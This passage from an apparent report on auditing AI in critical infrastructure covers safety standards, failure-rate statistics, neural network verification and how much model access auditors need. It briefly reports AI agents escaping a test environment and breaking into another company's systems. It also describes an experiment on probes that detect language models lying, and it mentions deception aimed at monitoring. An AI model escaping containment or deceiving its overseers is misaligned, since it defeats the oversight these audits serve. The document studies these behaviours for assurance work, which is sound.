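The fixed alarms and shut-offs in these examples belong to functional safety, the part of engineering concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and a higher level requires a lower chance of dangerous failure. An auditor can use the standard to judge the conventional safeguards at the water works even if it does not suit the AI model.

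The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and adds requirements on how independent safety assessors must be. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published under the same title divides AI into classes. The standard would cover class I software directly, and class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would not extend to class III algorithms.

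The classes come from an international technical report that India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). They reflect how far engineers can show that a technology meets existing safety standards. This is easier to show for a model based on well-understood physics than for one that learned patterns nobody can explain scientifically. The water works' contamination model would probably not be in class I.

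The additional rules for class II are still incomplete. The comment period on a draft of part 3 of the specification, which gives worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 covers both safety functions that use AI and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. For now, the conventional functions are much easier to audit. At the water works, a conventional shut-off can meet an established standard, so the auditor only has to show that the model cannot disable or override it.

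### Testing the argument for gaps

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A long, orderly argument can also make weak evidence look stronger. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, supports the objection. He found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The errors got through even though the project had an independent adviser.

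In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues recommend that the verification team test the model "to breaking point" with data hidden from the developers, so that the developers cannot prepare for the exact tests. They also recommend that verification be more independent for more critical models, up to using a separate organisation. However, hidden test data cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for.

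An auditor can reduce that risk by listing the hazards before reading the developer's list and then comparing the two. For each claim in the safety case, the auditor can write down what evidence would prove it false and check whether anyone has looked for that evidence. If the claim is that operators review every warning, for example, the auditor might search the logs for warnings that someone accepted within two seconds. The bias would remain without a safety case, because the same people would still choose the tests, and their assumptions would be harder to find.

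The final report should identify the site, model version and settings examined. It should separate claims that failed from claims that nobody could test, and list any evidence the auditor requested but did not receive. Otherwise a reader may assume, for example, that the model works during floods because the report doesn't mention them.

### A published audit: Waymo's robotaxis

In November 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a summary of two audits by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) says it is the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of the two programmes covered.

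One audit covered how Waymo builds and manages its safety case. TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether they followed the policies. It concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and followed best-practice guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium. The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a car in an unusual situation requests more information from a person. TÜV SÜD examined training and working practices, spent several days on site and found that the programme followed another AVSC best practice.

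Both audits were about processes. The summary lists no exclusions, but it does not mention any tests of the driving software, measurement of crash rates or check on whether the evidence in the safety case was strong enough to justify its conclusions. TÜV SÜD may also have judged Waymo partly against criteria that the company helped to shape. When TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's work with emergency services a year earlier, the company's head of safety best practices said that Waymo had "spent years informing industry best practices", according to Waymo (2024).

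Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo vehicle in Austin got in the way during the emergency response to a shooting. A police officer, in contact with the company, needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. An ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Even if Waymo followed all its audited procedures that day, the audits as described would not establish whether a minute is fast enough or whether 70 agents could cope with a citywide emergency.

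In a filing with California's utilities regulator about an outage in San Francisco, Waymo reported two cases in which first responders had to move its vehicles by hand. It also noted that nobody can be certain whether a car needed remote help unless an expert reviews the stop. An auditor who wanted to measure how often cars needed remote help would therefore have to review a sample of individual stops rather than rely on the company's totals.

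### A prototype for third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a more general procedure and published the materials for others to use. They call it assurance because it examines how people built a system as well as the results, and can begin before the system is finished.

The assessor first identifies who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. A set of interview questions covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people affected. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. A scoring table then rates each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for the process and the outcome. The report ends with recommendations and one of four overall grades:

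- The assessor did not have enough access to judge the system.
- Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
- The system meets the basic expectations but lacks evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The grade for inadequate access is a good idea for infrastructure, where a vendor may refuse to share its data. It prevents a system from passing just because evidence is missing.

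Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people at the firm and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. One participant described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, the team interviewed seven people. A user there wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost.

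Tests on the model alone could easily have missed these problems. But neither system ran critical infrastructure. The team also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the half of the method that assesses outcomes. Six experts reviewed the design after a ten-minute presentation, and most found it sound, though one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

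The scoring would need changes for a water works because it gives every category equal weight, so a company could offset poor testing with good planning. AMLAS is better suited because it starts from the hazards, and a missed contamination event counts for more than a disorganized business plan. The interviews could still help an AMLAS auditor find out why the company wanted the model and who now understands it.

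### When an old finding lapses

An audit finding applies to a particular model in a particular plant, and either can change. Even if the software stays the same, accuracy can drift when incoming data no longer resemble the training data, as could happen if the water works added a new river intake. The auditor's report should therefore state which measurements to watch and what level should trigger a new review. Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing live inputs statistically with the training data, which can reveal a shift before anyone has confirmed a missed event.

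Retraining changes the model itself. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage at every update, including the tests in the wider system. If the developers have seen which examples the old model failed, the auditor will also need new test data that they haven't seen. The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that models that keep learning during use gradually move away from the behaviour engineers tested, which makes them even harder to audit.

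Suppliers can change a system without the operator asking. Ampyx Cyber, writing after the federal grid audits, lists seven kinds of change that should reopen a decision about an AI tool:

- a new identity or service account for the tool
- wider permissions
- connections to more systems or data
- a new model version
- changes to the points where a person must approve an action
- new features that the vendor manages
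- a software package or update

Some changes that call for a re-audit matter most for AI agents. An assistant that could only read maintenance records may gain permission to submit work orders, and later to carry them out. The model could stay the same throughout, so repeating the old accuracy tests would not detect the new permissions. The auditor would need a record of the agent's permissions before and after the change, and would need to test what the agent can actually do. A vendor can also update a model without altering anything that grid operators must record in their configuration baseline. Contracts should therefore require notice of such updates, and CISA adds that operators should be able to switch off AI features.

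A full audit after every change would be too expensive, so regulators have looked for ways to approve some changes in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and what their effects could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can follow it to make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally still needs a new application.

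The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale or first use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not count. For most critical infrastructure, the new assessment is again the provider's own internal check, and the provider also makes the initial judgement about whether a change is substantial.

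Both approaches deal with changes to the product, so they can miss changes in the plant. The new river intake would change the water but not the AI system, so the legal approval could stay valid after the evidence behind it no longer applied. An audit agreement for the water works could cover both kinds of change. It might allow monthly retraining on data from the same sensors if each new version passes fresh hidden tests and detects every listed contaminant at least as well as before. A new water source would require the auditor to repeat the contamination tests, and letting the system start pumps as well as stop them would require a new hazard analysis.

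## What can testing and mathematical proof establish?

A single test shows how a system behaves on one input. A long run of successful tests supports a claim about how often the system will fail, but showing that failures are very rare takes a very long run. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. So far, proofs work mainly for fairly small models, and only for properties that can be stated precisely.

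### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose that the contamination model at the water works misses a fraction p of contamination events, and that each test is independent of the others. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants 95% confidence looks for the n at which a model this bad would pass every test only 5% of the time:

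(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, the exact minimum is 299 tests without a failure, and for 99% confidence it is 459. An auditor who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs 473 tests for 95% confidence.

Equipment that runs continuously has a failure rate per hour. If the rate is r, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−rT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most r takes about 3/r hours without a failure. A common target for serious hazards is at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the minimum for safety integrity level 3 under IEC 61508. Showing this takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit.

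The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were worse than the target, a run this long without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model meets the target may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the model was to meet the target before testing began.

### How the assumptions fail in a plant

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures and warn against using them carelessly. Safety assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to claim a safety level by putting the hours from their operating logs into the formula. Ladkin and Littlewood think this usually fails because the formula's conditions do not hold.

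The formula assumes that trials are independent. If 299 test cases are made by slightly altering the records of one storm, they are closer to one test than to 299. The formula suits a shut-off that returns to the same starting state after each use, but many monitoring models carry information from one hour to the next, so their trials may not be independent. Even a restart may not clear all of a system's memory. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

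Ladkin and Littlewood insist that software's past record can predict its future failures only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and that a similar distribution is not enough. Some software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and its normal function stops while the mode is active. If that combination never occurred at one site but occasionally occurs at another, years of good records from the first site will not predict the failures at the second. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

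Strictly, a system's operating history counts as evidence only while the system is unchanged, so each new version of a model has no operating history when it starts. If the operator retrains the model every month, each version builds up about 730 hours, which supports a claim of no more than one failure in 243 hours.

The calculation must count every failure, including those that nobody noticed. Southern Water's log of failure-free hours, for example, could include many hours in which the pump model missed a blockage and nobody noticed.

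### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Two papers in 1993 argued that the most critical software needs more reliability than tests can demonstrate. In one of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can show they have achieved.

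Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two ways to avoid the huge number of tests needed to show that software is extremely reliable. Reliability growth models predict future failures from past ones as engineers find and fix faults, but they still need too much testing. Engineers can also run several separately written programs together, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. If the programs failed independently, each could be much less reliable than the combined system. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, because joint failures would be extremely rare.

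The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by researchers at RAND, a US think tank. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do this. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, estimated that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe.

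In 2025, Strigini still accepted that conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety, according to an email that Jones (2025) quoted to a safety mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The conclusion also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The practical replies to the 1993 argument all add other evidence or reduce what the model has to achieve.

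### Getting more from limited tests

An auditor can pool operating hours from many units. Southern Water planned up to 3,500 monitoring devices for its pumps, and that many would log 30 million hours in just under a year. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in a year if each drove 250 miles a day. But the auditor can add up the hours only if the units run the same software in similar conditions. One station with unusual pipework could also fail far more often than the average, and the total would not show it. And most of the evidence arrives after people have started relying on the system. If the true rate were one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, 3,500 units would have about three in the first year.

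Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor already believes. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating such confidence formally in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, because uncertainty is unavoidable and expert judgement will keep playing a part. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a device fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. At worst, the device fails exactly that often if the assessor is right, and every time if the assessor is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 1% doubt.

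Successful tests quickly reduce doubt about whether a device works, because one that always fails would not pass even one test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that some simple shut-off logic contains no faults, and then sees it respond correctly to 300 demands. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about 1 in 7,600, however often the logic would fail if it had faults. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, the figure is about 1 in 1,100. An auditor should therefore ask what justifies the starting belief. A thorough inspection might justify 90% for a few lines of shut-off logic, but hardly for a neural network, which engineers expect to make some mistakes.

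### Simulating rare events

Nothing goes wrong in most hours of an ordinary simulation, so rare-event simulation concentrates on dangerous conditions and then corrects for how seldom they occur. Suppose heavy rain coincides with a stuck chlorine sensor for one hour in 100,000. If an auditor simulates 3,000 independent hours of this kind and the model handles them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails in at most 1 of 1,000 such hours. The combination would then cause at most one failure in 100 million hours of operation. Direct testing would need 300 million hours without a failure to establish the same bound.

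Importance sampling, a more general version, simulates many kinds of conditions, with far more emergencies than a real plant would see. Each simulated failure then counts according to how common its conditions are at the plant compared with the simulation. If storms are 50 times as common in the simulation as at the plant, a failure in a storm counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

Another technique, splitting, suits accidents that build up in stages. The simulator keeps the runs that come closest to an accident and starts new runs from those points. If one run in ten gets through each of six stages, the accident has a probability of one in a million. The auditor can estimate the probability of passing each stage from perhaps a few hundred runs instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million event.

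These figures depend on the simulator and on the assumed frequencies. If sensors stick during storms ten times as often as the auditor assumed, the failure rate is ten times higher. A simulator without GPS interference would also not have revealed the fault that the jammer exposed. An auditor should compare the simulated results with real incidents where possible and repeat the calculation with more pessimistic frequencies.

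### Asking less of the model

An independent safeguard lowers the reliability that testing must establish for the model itself. If the contamination model misses 1 event in 100 and a separate shut-off fails in 1 of 1,000, both fail in 1 of 100,000, provided the failures are independent. The auditor then needs 299 tests of the model and about 3,000 of the shut-off, all without a failure, instead of 300,000 of the two combined.

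A small dependence between the model and the shut-off can undo much of the benefit of having both. If 1% of the model's misses come from a frozen sensor that also disables the shut-off, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. The auditor therefore has to check for shared sensors and other common causes of failure, such as a power supply, a network switch or a technician who calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument.

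For most plants, pairing the model with a simple shut-off is probably the most practical reply to the 1993 argument. Auditors can run a few hundred well-designed tests of a model in an ordinary audit, and engineers already know how to demonstrate the reliability of a simple shut-off. The approach is less useful when no safe shut-off exists, for instance when stopping a pump would endanger the water supply.

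### How a proof about a neural network works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the general method. At the water works it could run as follows:

1. The auditor defines a set of inputs, such as every combination of readings with chlorine below a stated minimum and flow between two stated values.
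2. The auditor defines the forbidden output, in this case no warning.
3. The verifier uses the network's weights to calculate a range that certainly contains every value in the first layer, then does the same for each later layer until it reaches the output.
4. If the output range excludes the forbidden output, the verifier has proved the property for the whole set. Otherwise the result is still unknown, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones.
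5. The verifier then divides the problem into smaller cases, which have tighter ranges, and also looks for an actual input that breaks the property. It continues until it has proved every case, found such a counterexample or run out of time.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of why the ranges can be too wide. Two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates a = x + y and b = x − y, and the output is a + b. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so a verifier that uses only these ranges calculates an output range of −4 to 4. But y cancels out, so the output is 2x and always lies between −2 and 2. If outputs above 3 are forbidden, the simple method cannot determine whether they can occur. A method that tracks how a and b depend on x and y can prove that they cannot.

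Dividing the problem into cases can take a very long time. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When the verifier cannot determine which will happen, it may have to check both possibilities, and 50 such units could produce about a million billion cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Tools for large networks therefore usually return "unknown" for some properties, but they are designed never to report a false property as proved.

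All these calculations use the weights, so the verifier needs white-box access. An auditor who can only submit inputs could find a counterexample by luck, but could generally prove a property only by trying every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different ten-word sequences.

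### Proofs for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework for such proofs in power systems. Their networks judged whether a grid was operating safely. The criteria included whether the grid could keep running after losing any single component and whether it would settle after a small disturbance. The method found the ranges of inputs that a network would classify as safe or unsafe, and small input changes that would make it give the wrong answer. The largest test grid had 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

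Some earlier verification methods used mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU unit in a neural network with a yes-or-no variable and becomes very slow for large networks. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) translated power-system problems, including the physical equations of the grid, into the format that newer verifiers use.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) checked neural networks against all the operating limits of grids with 57 to 793 buses. The networks, which had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each, predict the cheapest safe way to run the generators much faster than conventional software can calculate it. The verifier calculated a guaranteed upper bound on how far each network could ever exceed a limit. These bounds were higher than the worst violations among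 5,000 test samples. Even if none of those samples had broken a limit, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700.

The team also trained some networks to reduce the worst case. With one design, generator voltages could exceed their limits by at most a tenth of the nominal voltage, and on the 118-bus grid they could not exceed them at all. That design leaves the rest of the grid to a conventional solver, whose results the verifier cannot check directly. A second design predicts the voltage at every bus, so the verifier can check every limit, but its answers do not balance supply and demand exactly. An auditor would have to decide whether checking every limit justifies accepting that error.

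The networks were trained and tested with loads between 60% and 100% of each grid's nominal value. Proofs for that range would not cover a very cold morning that pushed demand above it.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best recent evidence comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

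| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
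| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the collision-warning properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026 the winner settled each property within about two minutes. The power-flow results are the most relevant to the grid. The people who proposed the power-flow properties had chosen cases in which a simple automated search found no violation, but α,β-CROWN found violations in six, which an auditor relying on the simple search would have missed.

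The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The image classifier has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, but some of its properties involve changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also contain calculations that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these properties, had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so the remaining ones are a poor test of whether a tool reports false proofs.

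Proofs about complete language models are still a long way off. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. They cover the attention calculations in its first layers, not the text it produces. An auditor therefore cannot expect a proof that a control-room assistant will never give dangerous advice. A proof about a small network that monitors pumps or predicts voltages is much more realistic.

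Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and not on another. An auditor can reduce these risks by using a second verifier, running any counterexample on the plant's own computer and requiring a safety margin. The competition's organisers hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check.

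### What a proof leaves out

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability must state which properties and conditions it covers. A mathematical proof covers only the property and inputs that someone specified. For example, a water contamination model that gave a warning every minute would satisfy the property "always warn when chlorine is low" but would be useless. The auditor would also need a property that specifies when the model must not warn, and tests of how well it distinguishes safe water from contaminated water.

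A proof describes how the model responds to the readings it receives, which may not reflect the actual condition of the water. If a chlorine sensor freezes at a normal value during contamination, the model can behave exactly as proved and still give no warning. The same can happen if the software between the sensor and the model converts units incorrectly. Testing the whole installation is the way to find such faults.

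Proof and testing can support each other, though. If a proof covers a certain range of readings, the property can fail only when the readings leave that range or the plant runs a different model from the one in the proof. The operator can count the hours outside the range much more easily than missed contamination events. About three and a half years without leaving the range would support a claim that this happens in at most one hour in 10,000, if the hours were independent. Weather makes neighbouring hours alike, so the real evidence would be weaker. If the operator also switches to conventional control at the edge of the range, the plant does not rely on the model outside it.

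## How much access to the model does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how often a waterworks' contamination model misses an event can send it test readings and count the events it misses. To prove that the model gives a warning for every reading in a certain range, the auditor needs its weights. Researchers disagree about how much access other questions require, such as whether a model has faults that ordinary tests would not trigger, or whether its developer has hidden something in it. Asking for more access than the question requires can backfire, because vendors often resist to protect their trade secrets.

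### The case against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

Critics of black-box access mainly object that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can establish how a system will behave on all other inputs. Auditors also find failures only on the inputs they test, and a developer who knows the tests can prepare for them. With black-box access, auditors can't see which part of a system failed. If a filter suppressed repeated warnings from a contamination model, an auditor who saw no warning could not tell whether the model or the filter was responsible.

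Grey-box access makes it easier to search for failures. Suppose the auditor lowers the flow reading slightly and the model still gives a warning. An auditor with black-box access would see only the warning, but one with grey-box access might also see that the model's estimated probability of contamination has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, and keep lowering the reading until the warning disappears.

White-box access makes the search much faster. The auditor can calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each input, and then alter all the readings at once in the most damaging direction. According to Casper and colleagues, some black-box attacks are just slow ways of estimating the same gradient from many queries. An auditor with white-box access can also do things that queries do not allow:

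- Changing the activations directly can expose a failure even when the input that would trigger it is hard to find.
- Studying the activations can show what information the model uses. If they contain no trace of a user's politics, that is better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to them than a set of sample conversations would be.
- Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, can reveal whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

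Casper and colleagues reviewed these techniques but did not measure how many more faults auditors find with them. Most of their examples come from image and language models. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, and the results match how that system would behave in practice. Cen and Alur leave open which contexts call for more. Their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can also send queries. But Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit has to be rigorous, while Cen and Alur would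 want a reason for it in each context.

### Access and trust in the developer

The access an auditor needs also depends on how much the auditor trusts the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. Each level adds to the access at the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Length | What the auditor could still miss |
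|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions, with output scores and with safety filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some internal signals, with all safeguards removable | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | White-box access to all the company's models | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
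| 4. Very high | Inspection of weights, settings and hardware at any time | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 access as black-box, but Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box because it includes the scores behind the model's outputs. At this level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. Only level 4 is meant to rule out serious deception by the company.

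Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced models and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was already achievable.

Few water companies could pay that much to audit one model. But a plant's model may be much easier to examine than a large language model. The power-flow networks in the 2026 verification competition had at most 680,000 parameters, few enough for an auditor to study on an ordinary computer if the vendor agreed.

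Investigators of the most advanced models can get even less access than level 1 provides. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

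### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves as the auditor gets more access to the target model, more data and more computing power. The auditor was a small neural network called a probe. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts the probe had, and computing power by the number of parameters it contained. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score behind that answer, and further levels added the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The team ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices.

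*Fairness gaps.* In this task the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs and its own artificial training data. The gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates, so a model that approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other has a gap of 0.20. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

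Access matters little here because the gap between groups is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The finding about probe size is less general. An auditor could estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average output from the other's, which takes almost no computing power. The standard error would be at most 0.10 with 50 queries per group and at most 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor who wants to know whether a pump model sends alerts more readily in one town than in another should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

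*Substituted answers.* A dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The targets were 1,500 small classifiers, again with artificial data. To make the substitution hard to spot, the team used the closest input that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

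When the probe saw only the model's predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size, because a bare yes or no contains no sign of which input produced it. On average, access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. With every layer visible, the average AUROC was about 0.69, so the probe was still a weak detector. More queries helped up to about 100, and larger probes rarely helped.

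An auditor who could run a copy of the model would not have this problem, because the developer would not be relaying the answers. The auditor would still have to confirm that the copy matched the model in use, a check that Brundage and colleagues include at level 2. Otherwise a vendor could supply a well-behaved version for the audit. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a case of manipulated testing. The cars' software recognised when emissions were being tested and ran the engine more cleanly only during the test.

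For the task on lies, the team used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The team gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

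Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Probes given only the text of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing the answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. For lies under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts often made these results slightly worse, and for some lies extra access did too.

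Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of the instruction to lie. That makes the high scores less relevant to a control-room assistant, which probably nobody has explicitly told to lie. An auditor using such a probe in a plant should expect a score closer to the lower figure until tests there show otherwise.

### The exchange rate between resources

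Goyal and colleagues plot their results as level curves, which work like contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of resources that give the same quality of audit. If a curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can exchange one resource for the other, and the curve gives the rate. The averages for lie detection are a simple example:

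| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor without access to the layer could make up most of the difference with more transcripts, but would need both for the best result.

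For substituted answers, no number of queries could make up for having the lowest level of access, where the auditor sees only predictions. In the fairness task, an auditor would gain little by giving up queries for more access. A vendor's offer of more queries instead of more access may therefore be fair for one audit question and worthless for another.

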